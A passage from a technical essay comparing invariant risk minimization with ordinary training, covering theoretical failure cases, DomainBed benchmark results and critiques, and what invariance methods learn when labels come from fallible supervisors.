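3. Outside the balls, output all the features, and weight them as ERM would.

When the spurious features have variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so a realistic dataset would contain no examples outside. The IRM penalty shrinks with $p^2$, so it is practically zero. The predictor's losses are also almost as stable across environments as the best invariant predictor's, so risk extrapolation doesn't detect the problem either.

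In a new environment whose averages are far from those of every training environment, nearly every example falls outside the balls. The predictor then gives the same answers as ERM. If the spurious correlations have reversed strongly enough, it gets about 97% of examples wrong.

This theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient-based training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the theorem relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. A trainer could prevent this by collecting environments that cover the whole range of possible conditions, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM could be expected to do just as well with such data.

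### When the practical penalty selects the wrong rule

Kamath and colleagues found a failure with only two features. They reduce the coloured digits to a digit bit $X_1$, a colour bit $X_2$ and a label $Y$, each $+1$ or $-1$. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both training environments. The colour disagrees 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is both more stable and more accurate as a predictor of the label.

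Full IRM requires that no function of the representation predict better in any one environment than the shared classifier does. The practical version, IRMv1, checks only whether multiplying the outputs by a constant would help. With squared error, a rule $\varphi = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ passes this check if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

in every environment. Here $a = 0.8$ is the correlation between digit and label, and $b_e$ is the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves

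$$2w_1w_2a = w_2.$$

One solution is $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 = 0.8$, which uses only the digit. Another is $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$ with $w_2 = \sqrt{1/2 - 1/(4a^2)} \approx 0.33$. The second has a lower training loss, so the practical version selects it when the penalty is very large. The last column gives each rule's loss when the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Objective | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Training losses | Loss after reversal |
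|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on colour more than ERM does. Its rule passes the check because two errors cancel out. When both bits are $+1$, the rule outputs 0.956, slightly above the average label of 0.946 in the first environment. When the digit is $+1$ and the colour is $-1$, it outputs 0.294, below the average label of 0.385. Scaling all the outputs up or down would correct one error and worsen the other.

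Adding environments doesn't help if the colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each of them. Raising the penalty weight increases the reliance on colour. The bad solution exists only when the digit disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time or more than about 85.4%. The original Colored MNIST didn't reveal the problem because 25% of its labels were flipped. Less label noise would have made the practical penalty less reliable. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the new error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but was not clearly worse.

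Full IRM can also select a poor rule, because more than one rule may be invariant. In another of their examples, two features are equally reliable when they are informative, but the second is uninformative more often in some environments than in others. A rule based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while a rule based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ describes the environment and lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second feature, and in some later environments its rule is hardly better than always predicting zero.

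### Why is classification harder than regression?

A linear regression can apply far outside the range of its training data because a few well-placed points determine the slope. In linear regression, IRM finds the right rule if it has more than $2d$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that linear classification has no comparable guarantee.

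Suppose the invariant features separate the two classes with a gap between them. Many boundaries fit through the gap, and no algorithm can determine from the training data which one produced the labels. If a new environment contains examples on which these boundaries disagree, an algorithm that picked the wrong one will make mistakes. A guarantee therefore requires overlapping support, meaning that the values of the invariant features in new environments must already occur in training.

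Overlap in the invariant features is still not enough for IRM. Suppose the label equals an invariant bit $X_{\text{inv}}$, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious bit $X_{\text{spu}}$ usually has the same value. Consider the rule

$$\text{predict 1 if } X_{\text{inv}} + 0.9\,X_{\text{spu}} \ge 0.95.$$

The rule classifies all four combinations of the bits correctly. Because it makes no errors, it can't be improved, so it satisfies the IRM constraint in every environment, however many there are. If a new environment contains examples with $X_{\text{inv}} = 0$ and $X_{\text{spu}} = 2$, the sum is 1.8 and the rule misclassifies them.

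Ahuja and colleagues prove that in problems like this one, ERM and IRM succeed or fail together. Both succeed if training covers the combinations of invariant and spurious features that appear later, and both fail if the spurious features take new values. The theorem applies when the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled datasets are of this kind, since a person labelling a cow looks at the animal, not the grass.

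Colored MNIST differs from ordinary labelled data because its colours follow the labels after some have been flipped, so the colours contain information about the label that the digit doesn't. IRM's success there is therefore weak evidence that it would help on ordinary data.

### What does a preference for simplicity add?

Ahuja and colleagues add a second principle, the information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the label. Among the invariant predictors that are accurate enough, their method selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it contains. If the spurious bit matches the invariant one 90% of the time, the options are:

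| Features kept | Entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Invariant only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Spurious only | 1 bit | 10% |

Keeping only the invariant bit is the lowest-entropy way to make no errors. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the method works more generally when the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise, even if the spurious features later take new values. Using a noisy copy adds entropy without improving accuracy, so minimizing the objective excludes it. Since entropy is hard to minimize directly, they add a second penalty to IRMv1, $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ is the variance of the model's output and $\gamma$ is the penalty's weight.

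The new term favors simple predictors, so it has the same weakness as simplicity bias. In another example from the paper, the label depends on whether two invariant bits differ, but is occasionally flipped at random. A spurious bit copies the resulting label, with errors that are rarer than the flips. The right rule needs both invariant bits, which have 2 bits of entropy, while the spurious rule needs only 1 bit and is more accurate in training. Only the invariance constraint rules out the spurious rule, because its error rate changes between environments.

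Invariance removes rules whose relation to the label changes, and the simplicity term chooses among the remaining rules. If a proxy is accurate enough, as stable as the intended concept, and simpler than it, the combined objective selects the proxy.

Balancing the terms can also be difficult. On a synthetic task with fully informative features and three environments, ERM had an error of 42% and IRM had an error of 45%, and adding the simplicity term reduced both to 0%. With six environments and the simplicity term, ERM had an error of 2%, but IRM had an error of 43%.

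Researchers who search for causes instead of training a representation also have to use size to choose among the sets of inputs that pass an invariance test. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, a set passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects. Many sets fit that description, and the smallest contains only the direct causes.

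One of Patel's conditions is that the environments differ in ways that expose the effects. The two regions in the river example violated it because only the rainfall changed, so the set containing both rainfall and the gauge passed the test. The other condition is that the environments also make any set that leaves out a real cause fail the test, which usually means changing each cause in some environment.

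### When does more data help?

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compare how much data the two methods need. The result depends on why the spurious feature is correlated with the label.

If the relation between the whole input and the label is the same in every environment, and only the mix of inputs changes, both methods approach the same correct predictor. This is called covariate shift. For squared error and a finite set of candidate predictors that includes the correct one, the number of examples that guarantees a nearly optimal result with ERM is

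$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

$L$ is the largest possible loss, $\nu$ the excess loss the trainer will tolerate, $|H|$ the number of candidates, and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. When $|H|$ is large, the formula for IRM is the same except that $4|H|$ replaces $2|H|$. IRM has no advantage in this case, but it needs little extra data, only 4% more examples with a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$.

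ERM has a lasting disadvantage when the spurious feature contains information about the noise in the label. This happens when the feature is an effect of the label, as the gauge reading is of the river's level, or when a hidden cause influences both. In the earlier regression example, ERM would have relied mostly on the gauge even with more data. For linear models of this kind, if the environments vary enough, IRM gets within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right weights with a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data.

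The guarantee extends to polynomial models, but the number of environments needed grows roughly as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and degree $p$. A quadratic rule with ten inputs would need on the order of 100 environments.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested the distinction on versions of the coloured digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. When they created the colour correlation only by choosing which images to keep, so that colour added nothing to what the digit revealed, IRM and ERM performed about equally well. When colour followed the noisy label, IRM did better. When a hidden factor linked colour and label, IRM's error was 45%, close to guessing, and ERM's was 70%.

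Large networks can fit every training label, which creates a further problem. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that, in some linear settings with more parameters than examples, no algorithm that always fits its training data perfectly can learn an invariant classifier. An algorithm that allows some training errors can succeed on the same data. Group DRO had a similar difficulty on the hair-colour task, where it needed early stopping.

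### What would a trainer have to check?

Small samples can make a stable relation look unstable. In one example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the environments' error rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. The only solution they then found for the strict form of practical IRM always predicted zero. A moderate penalty was more robust, but they know of no principled way to choose its weight. Two natural tests for invariance should wrongly reject invariant sets 5% of the time, but Patel found that they did so 49% and 100% of the time.

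Stability during training also doesn't guarantee stability later. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous range of environments in which the digit is wrong 10% of the time up to a certain point, after which its error rate changes. Even infinitely many training environments from before that point would not reveal the change. They also prove that almost any two environments are enough for full IRM if the number of possible inputs is finite and the environments vary smoothly in a strict mathematical sense. However, a trainer has to assume that smoothness.

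The table lists the main conditions and what a trainer can check without true labels, meaning labels known to follow the intended concept.

| Condition | What the trainer can check without true labels |
|---|---|
| There are enough environments for the number of spurious dimensions | The number of environments, but not the number of spurious dimensions |
| The spurious relation varies between environments | How a suspected feature's relation to the available labels varies, but not whether anyone has overlooked a feature |
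| The environments overlap with one another and with later data | Whether the inputs cover similar ranges, using unlabelled examples, but not whether the intended features do if nobody knows which they are |
| Each environment has enough data | The size of the smallest environment, and whether the penalty stays low on new examples with the same kind of labels |
| The intended concept has the same relation to the label everywhere | Nothing conclusive, because a stable relation to the available labels could belong to a proxy |

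The theorems take the last condition for granted, but a supervisor's errors can violate it.

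## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training in practice?

When the colours reversed on the coloured digits, IRM was about 50 points more accurate than ordinary training. On more realistic image datasets, researchers have mostly found no advantage, and they disagree about whether the cause is IRM or the datasets.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran the best-known comparison, using a test suite they built called DomainBed. It covers domain generalization, the problem of training on several environments and then predicting well in a new one from which the trainer has no data. New methods for this problem were appearing every year, but researchers tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same treatment on seven image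 datasets:

| Dataset | What the model recognizes | What differs between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low or high digits | How often colour matches the label |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits | Angle of rotation, from 0° to 75° |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | Four collections of photographs |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
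| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | Four wildlife-camera locations |
| DomainNet | Many kinds of object | Six styles of image |

The first version of DomainBed includes nine training methods, among them ERM, IRM and group DRO. CORAL, MMD and DANN push the network's internal features toward the same distribution in every environment. CORAL, for instance, matches the features' means and covariances. C-DANN aligns the feature distributions separately for each class. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG uses meta-learning to train the network to generalize from some environments to others.

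The feature-matching methods CORAL, MMD and DANN try to remove all information about the environment from the features, so that $\Phi(X) \perp E$. IRM aims for $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, which allows the features to contain information about the environment as long as knowing the environment wouldn't help predict the label once the features are known.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same tuning budget of 20 random hyperparameter settings (such as the learning rate and the penalty weight $\lambda$) for each environment held out as the test. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. For all datasets except the digits, they started from the same pretrained network, ResNet-50, and applied the same random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images.

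They then chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

- **Training-environment validation.** Hold back some examples from each training environment and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-environment-out.** Train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each of the others. Choose the setting with the best average, then retrain on all of them.
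- **Oracle.** Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment.

A real user couldn't apply the oracle rule, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They include it to see how much the methods could improve with better tuning.

The table gives the average accuracies of ERM, then IRM. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST and is calculated from the individual results.

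| How settings were chosen | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 and 66.0 | 52.0 and 51.8 | 69.5 and 68.4 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8 and 62.9 | 34.2 and 36.3 | 68.7 and 67.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 and 69.2 | 58.5 and 70.2 | 70.7 and 69.0 |

Across all the rules, the largest lead any of the eight alternatives had over ERM's average was 0.9 points, for MMD under leave-one-environment-out. IRM beat ERM's average only under the oracle rule, and that lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, the dataset IRM's inventors designed.

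The averages also make IRM look slightly worse than it was on most datasets. Under training-environment validation, more than four-fifths of its gap to ERM comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. Without DomainNet, their averages differ by 0.2 points. Matching ERM is still a weak result for a method that needs the data sorted into environments and an extra penalty to tune.

### Choosing a penalty without seeing the test environment

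IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST rises from 51.8% to 70.2% when the experimenters can tune it on the test environment. In the original experiment on these digits, a user who chose the method with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments would have seen about 87% for ERM and 71% for IRM. They would have chosen ERM, which did far worse once the relationship between colour and label reversed. The same rule would favour a weak IRM penalty over a strong one, because using colour improves accuracy on the training environments.

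Leaving out one environment at a time doesn't help if all the environments share the same misleading pattern. On the coloured digits, colour predicts the labels better than the digit does in both training environments, so colour looks like the better feature whichever environment the user leaves out. With only two training environments, leaving one out also means training each candidate on a single environment, so an invariance objective has no second environment to use for comparison.

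More careful tuning won't solve this problem, because the right penalty depends on whether the colours will reverse, and the training data don't contain that information. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. Any rule for choosing them has to assume something about how the new environment will relate to the old ones, and the two researchers regard these assumptions as untestable.

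The published version of the study, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained models. ERM averaged 66.6%, 63.2% and 68.7% under the three tuning rules, and IRM averaged 65.4%, 62.0% and 66.9%. IRM no longer led, even with oracle tuning. Its oracle score on DomainNet fell from 36.0% in the first version to 28.0%, with a standard error of about five points. IRM's results therefore depend heavily on which settings a random search tries.

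In the published results, CORAL averaged 65.0% under leave-one-environment-out, 1.8 points above ERM, although the text repeats that no method beats ERM by more than one point. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant, but CORAL had the highest average under all three rules. The paper recommends either CORAL or ERM to practitioners.

Ties are less surprising given that most of these methods can reproduce ordinary training (ERM). IRM is the same as ERM when $\lambda$ is zero, so a perfect tuning rule would never do worse with IRM than with ERM if the search included that setting. When IRM does worse, either the search didn't include the good settings or the tuning rule didn't select them.

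### Better ordinary training

In the published DomainBed study, using a larger network helped more than changing the training objective. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, and no invariance method gained that much over ERM on the same network. ERM also did better than the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find in earlier papers, partly because some of those papers had used ResNet-18.

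In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept the ordinary objective but tuned settings that earlier comparisons had mostly left fixed, including training length, starting weights, use of validation data and regularization. They report an improvement of more than 5% over earlier ERM baselines on five DomainBed datasets with ResNet-50, enough to outperform the leading specialized methods. An invariance method could probably benefit from some of the same changes, so this doesn't prove that the objective is irrelevant. But it does mean that outperforming a carelessly tuned baseline is very weak evidence for a new objective.

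### Has ordinary training already learned the right features?

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained an image classifier with ERM, then replaced its last layer with a logistic regression while keeping the other layers frozen. They fitted the regression on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common. For the bird photographs, this means as many waterbirds on land as on water, and likewise for landbirds.

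A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose one internal feature identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time, and another identifies the background, which matches the label in 95% of training images. If the two make independent errors, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

| Feature | Weight from the original training data | Weight from balanced data |
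|---|---|---|
| Bird | $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.2$ | 2.2 |
| Background | $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ | $\ln(0.50/0.50) = 0$ |

With the original weights, the network's prediction follows the background whenever the bird and background point to different labels. In balanced data, the background matches the label only half the time, so the new layer doesn't rely on it. Retraining only changes which of its existing features the network uses.

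Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to 93% on the bird photographs and from about 47% to 88% on the hair-colour task. Group DRO achieves similar results but needs group labels for the whole training set. The gains from retraining suggest that on these datasets, ERM's main fault is how it weights the features it has learned. If so, changing the whole representation with a new objective makes the problem harder than necessary.

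The method still depends on knowing which groups to balance and having correct labels for the examples in them. In the reviewer example, a trainer would need a balanced set of true and false answers, both convincing and unconvincing, marked by an expert. Balancing the groups using the reviewer's marks wouldn't work, because whether the reviewer accepts an answer would still predict every mark.

Invariance learned in training may not carry over to new environments. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) measures invariance in both training and unseen environments and finds that many algorithms achieve it only in the training ones. In other cases, invariance increases in both, but the features become less useful for classifying examples from the unseen environments.

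### Is IRM just hard to train?

Perhaps the principle is sound and researchers have been training IRM badly. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, noticed that studies on the coloured digits usually followed the original experiment and computed each update from all 50,000 training images. Smaller batches add randomness to the updates, which can help training escape poor solutions. With batches of about a thousand images, the average accuracy of seven IRM variants rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and differences between the variants mostly disappeared.

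Each model was also tested in 19 environments instead of one, with colour disagreeing with the label in 5% of images at one extreme and 95% at the other. The ranking of the methods depended on the test environment. A variant called IRM-Game did better than the original IRM in the usual test, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, but worse when colour disagreed less than 40% of the time. Across all 19 environments, ERM averaged 49.2% accuracy, with a gap of 91 points between its best and worst results. The original IRM, trained with small batches, averaged 68.3%, with a gap of two points.

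Zhang and colleagues then designed a variant of their own, BLOC-IRM. It fits a separate classifier for each environment, averages them into one, and penalizes the representation if the averaged classifier could be improved in any single environment. These are the average accuracies across test environments:

| Dataset | ERM | Original IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with misleading colours | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
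| Photographs paired with misleading digits | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Smiling faces, with hair colour as the spurious feature | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| PACS | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

Better training helps, but it explains little of the difference between the artificial and realistic datasets. IRM already led ERM by more than 20 points on the first two datasets, where the experimenters had built in a strong misleading feature. On PACS and VLCS, even the best variant beat ERM by only about 0.4 points, which is close to the variation between runs.

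Zhang and colleagues also varied the width of a small network trained on the coloured digits. Nearly all the IRM variants, including their own, became less accurate when the network was wider than the one in the original experiment. This suggests that IRM may work poorly in large models, although a wider digit classifier is still very different from a pretrained language model.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

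An invariance objective can help only if a spurious feature becomes misleading in the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment affects the relation between image and label. In the others, the environment changes how the images look but probably not what they show, as when a dog is sketched rather than photographed. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, also describes DomainBed as a test of generalization to new domains, with Colored MNIST as the exception.

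The theorems on covariate shift predict roughly equal results for ERM and IRM in this case, so even a supporter of IRM should have expected a tie on PACS.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this complaint into a test of the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that benchmarks with this pattern are faulty, because it shouldn't appear in a dataset where relying on spurious features hurts accuracy on shifted data. Many people had taken the pattern as evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice.

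Suppose one model identifies cows by the grass and another by the animal. In training, 95% of images have the expected background, so the first model is 95% accurate, while the second is 90% accurate everywhere. If 93% of images in a new environment have the expected background, the first model is still more accurate. The second is more accurate only when that share falls below 90%, so the model that relies on grass would score higher on a benchmark where the share always stays above 90%.

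According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen and colleagues applied their conditions to datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of more realistic datasets, and found accuracy on the line in many of them. They recommend prioritizing datasets without this pattern and warn against averaging results across datasets. DomainBed's headline figures are such averages, and the one dataset with a reversing spurious feature counts for a seventh of each.

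Their argument has a weakness as a defence of IRM, because if researchers collect data from different hospitals, cameras and photo libraries and rarely find a harmful spurious feature, perhaps such features are rare and ordinary training is good enough. Stanford HAI's article gives a medical counterexample from a set of chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

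Harmful cases like this may also be hidden inside benchmarks that look harmless overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset $s$ of a given size $S$ that solves

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) \quad \text{with } |s| = S.$$

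Here $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ lists the models' accuracies on data like their training data, and $\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}$ lists their accuracies on the chosen subset of the shifted data. A negative correlation means that models that look better in ordinary testing do worse on those examples. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower:

| Dataset | Size of subset | Share of test set |
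|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 25,000 | 47% |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.89 on the full set of wildlife-camera pictures, but $-0.77$ on a selected sixth of them. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

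To avoid the circularity of searching for a negative correlation and then reporting it, the team measured the final correlations on models that had played no part in the search. The correlations stayed negative, though their strength changed, when the two sets of models had entirely different architectures. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method wasn't simply collecting difficult or mislabelled images.

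The paper acknowledges the opposing view that a correlation that holds across the whole test set isn't spurious. It responds that a model can do well on average and still fail a particular group of patients. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the model is for. A model can rely on the tube if the goal is average accuracy on similar X-rays, but not if it needs to find untreated patients.

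None of this shows that IRM would do better on the hidden subsets, because the thousands of models differed in architecture, pretraining and settings, and the study didn't compare training objectives. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) provides more direct evidence by adding artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and then reversing them. Some domain generalization methods outperformed ERM, but the improvement was significant only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, those methods did far worse than ERM did on the same data without the added correlation.

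The benchmark critics are probably right that we can't learn much about how IRM handles a misleading proxy from its tie with ordinary training on PACS. But they haven't shown that IRM handles such a proxy well outside artificial datasets.

### Larger models and recent results

Most of these comparisons use networks that are tiny by current standards. Larger pretrained models are harder to test because they may have already seen the "new" environments. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines the standard benchmarks with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP does well on them without further training, and the environments within each benchmark are fairly similar to one another. The paper concludes that these benchmarks are too easy for large models and suggests that the pretraining data may have included the test images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give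 a similar warning about their own results. They found positive correlations for vision-language models even on the hidden subsets, but they don't treat this as evidence that such models are robust.

IRM's record on the older benchmarks hasn't improved. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports these accuracies on PACS:

| Method | Average | Sketches as the new environment |
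|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 78.5% |

Fishr penalizes differences between environments in the variance of the loss gradients, and it scored 1.7 points higher than ERM. This is some evidence that an invariance penalty can help on realistic images, even if IRM's doesn't. A mixture-of-experts method, which sends different inputs through different parts of a network, had the highest score in the same comparison, at 87.3%.

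For language models, the closest comparison is *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It trained them on several datasets and tested them on one left out of training. With the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1, this revealed an 8.4-point accuracy gap. The study then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They included DANN and several ways of reweighting the data, but not IRM. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

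The worst result came from removing the directions in the model's activations that identified which dataset a prompt came from. Those directions overlapped with the ones that indicated whether the prompt was malicious, so removing them also removed useful information. The directions for "this answer is true" and "the reviewer would accept it" could overlap in the same way, since the two agree on most answers. The remedies in the study were tuned reasonably but not exhaustively, so DANN might work with better settings.

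*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends DomainBed's approach to data that combine several types of input, with a standardized comparison of nine methods. It credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

### An inventor's assessment

Lopez-Paz helped create both IRM and DomainBed, a benchmark on which IRM did not stand out. In November 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited", citing DomainBed and the theoretical work on IRM's failures.

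He gives two reasons, the first being that labels contain too little information. Each label carries only a few bits, or at most one if it is a reviewer's right-or-wrong mark, and many different mechanisms could have produced the same labels. The second reason is that IRM's two-level problem is hard to solve, which forced researchers to use approximations such as IRMv1. Zhang and colleagues found that better training brought only small gains on realistic images, which makes the second reason look less important, at least for such images. The lack of information is harder to fix with a better optimizer, and it is why Lopez-Paz now places his hopes in the longer outputs of language models.

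Lopez-Paz also considers whether enough data could make an invariance objective unnecessary. A model might see every correlation in every environment, including the environments where that correlation fails, and could then learn which ones to trust through ordinary training. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so a model in use will always face some conditions that its training data didn't cover.

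## What does invariance select when the labels come from a fallible supervisor?

A small illustrative model is enough to work out which concept invariant risk minimization (IRM) selects when the labels contain a supervisor's errors.

In this setup, half of all answers are true, and supervisors mark each answer "yes" or "no". Each supervisor accepts false answers as often as they reject true ones. The strong model has unlimited data and can predict perfectly from an answer's text both whether the answer is true and how each supervisor would mark it. Real models can do neither perfectly, so the results describe a limiting case.

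### One supervisor

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for the usual loss functions, a representation passes IRM's test if examples with the same features are labeled "yes" equally often in every environment where those features occur.

Suppose one reviewer marks answers about history and chemistry, and the trainer treats the two subjects as environments. The reviewer is right about 90% of the history answers and 70% of the chemistry answers.

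| What the model reports | "Yes" marks among accepted history answers | "Yes" marks among accepted chemistry answers | Passes the test? | Marks it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is true | 90% | 70% | No | 20% |
| Whether the reviewer would accept it | 100% | 100% | Yes | 0% |

A classifier that predicts the reviewer's marks from the truth should be 90% confident in history and 70% confident in chemistry. Since no single classifier based on truth is best for both subjects, IRM discards truth as a spurious feature. It keeps the reviewer's verdict, which matches every mark in both subjects.

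IRM would still select the reviewer's verdict over the truth if the reviewer were equally accurate on both subjects. Both rules would then satisfy the invariance condition, but the verdict would have the lower loss. Ordinary training (ERM) also selects the verdict. Risk extrapolation and group DRO do too, because a rule that matches every label leaves no losses to equalize or reduce.

In their regression example, Arjovsky and colleagues describe the invariant rule as the causal explanation of the outcome. Here the outcome is the mark, and the reviewer's opinion causes it, so IRM would find the reviewer's opinion even if it worked perfectly.

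### Several supervisors

Using several supervisors should help, because imitating one means contradicting another whenever the two disagree. Suppose the supervisors all mark the same set of answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each supervisor's marks form one environment.

Imitating a single supervisor now fails the test, because when the first supervisor says "yes", that supervisor's mark is always "yes" but the second supervisor's is "yes" only 68% of the time. Judging answers by whether they are true passes, because every supervisor accepts 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones.

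Unfortunately, the share of supervisors who would accept an answer also passes the invariance test. Among the answers that half of them would accept, each supervisor accepts half. This share is also the best prediction of a label when the model doesn't know which supervisor gave it, so ERM learns it from the pooled labels. IRM takes the most accurate rule that passes the test, so it learns the same rule as ERM.

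To turn the vote share into yes-or-no answers, the model can follow the majority and break ties at random:

| Supervisors | Weak labels matched | Truths matched, independent errors | Truths matched, shared errors on 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 81.4% | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Limit for very many | 80% | 100% | 90% |

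The truth matches 80% of the weak labels. With two supervisors, the voting rule matches more of them than the truth does, but it is no more accurate than either supervisor alone. With three or more supervisors, the majority starts to correct individual mistakes. This improvement comes from collecting labels from more supervisors, and ordinary training achieves all of it.

In the last column, each supervisor is still right 80% of the time, but all of them make the same mistake on 10% of answers. Adding supervisors therefore cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Unanimous agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. When three supervisors agree, they are wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 1.5% when their errors are independent.

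Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting labels from different people who might make different mistakes, along with a small amount of data collected with extreme care. Hiring more people who went through the same training may produce more labels without making the errors much more independent.

### When supervisors mark different answers

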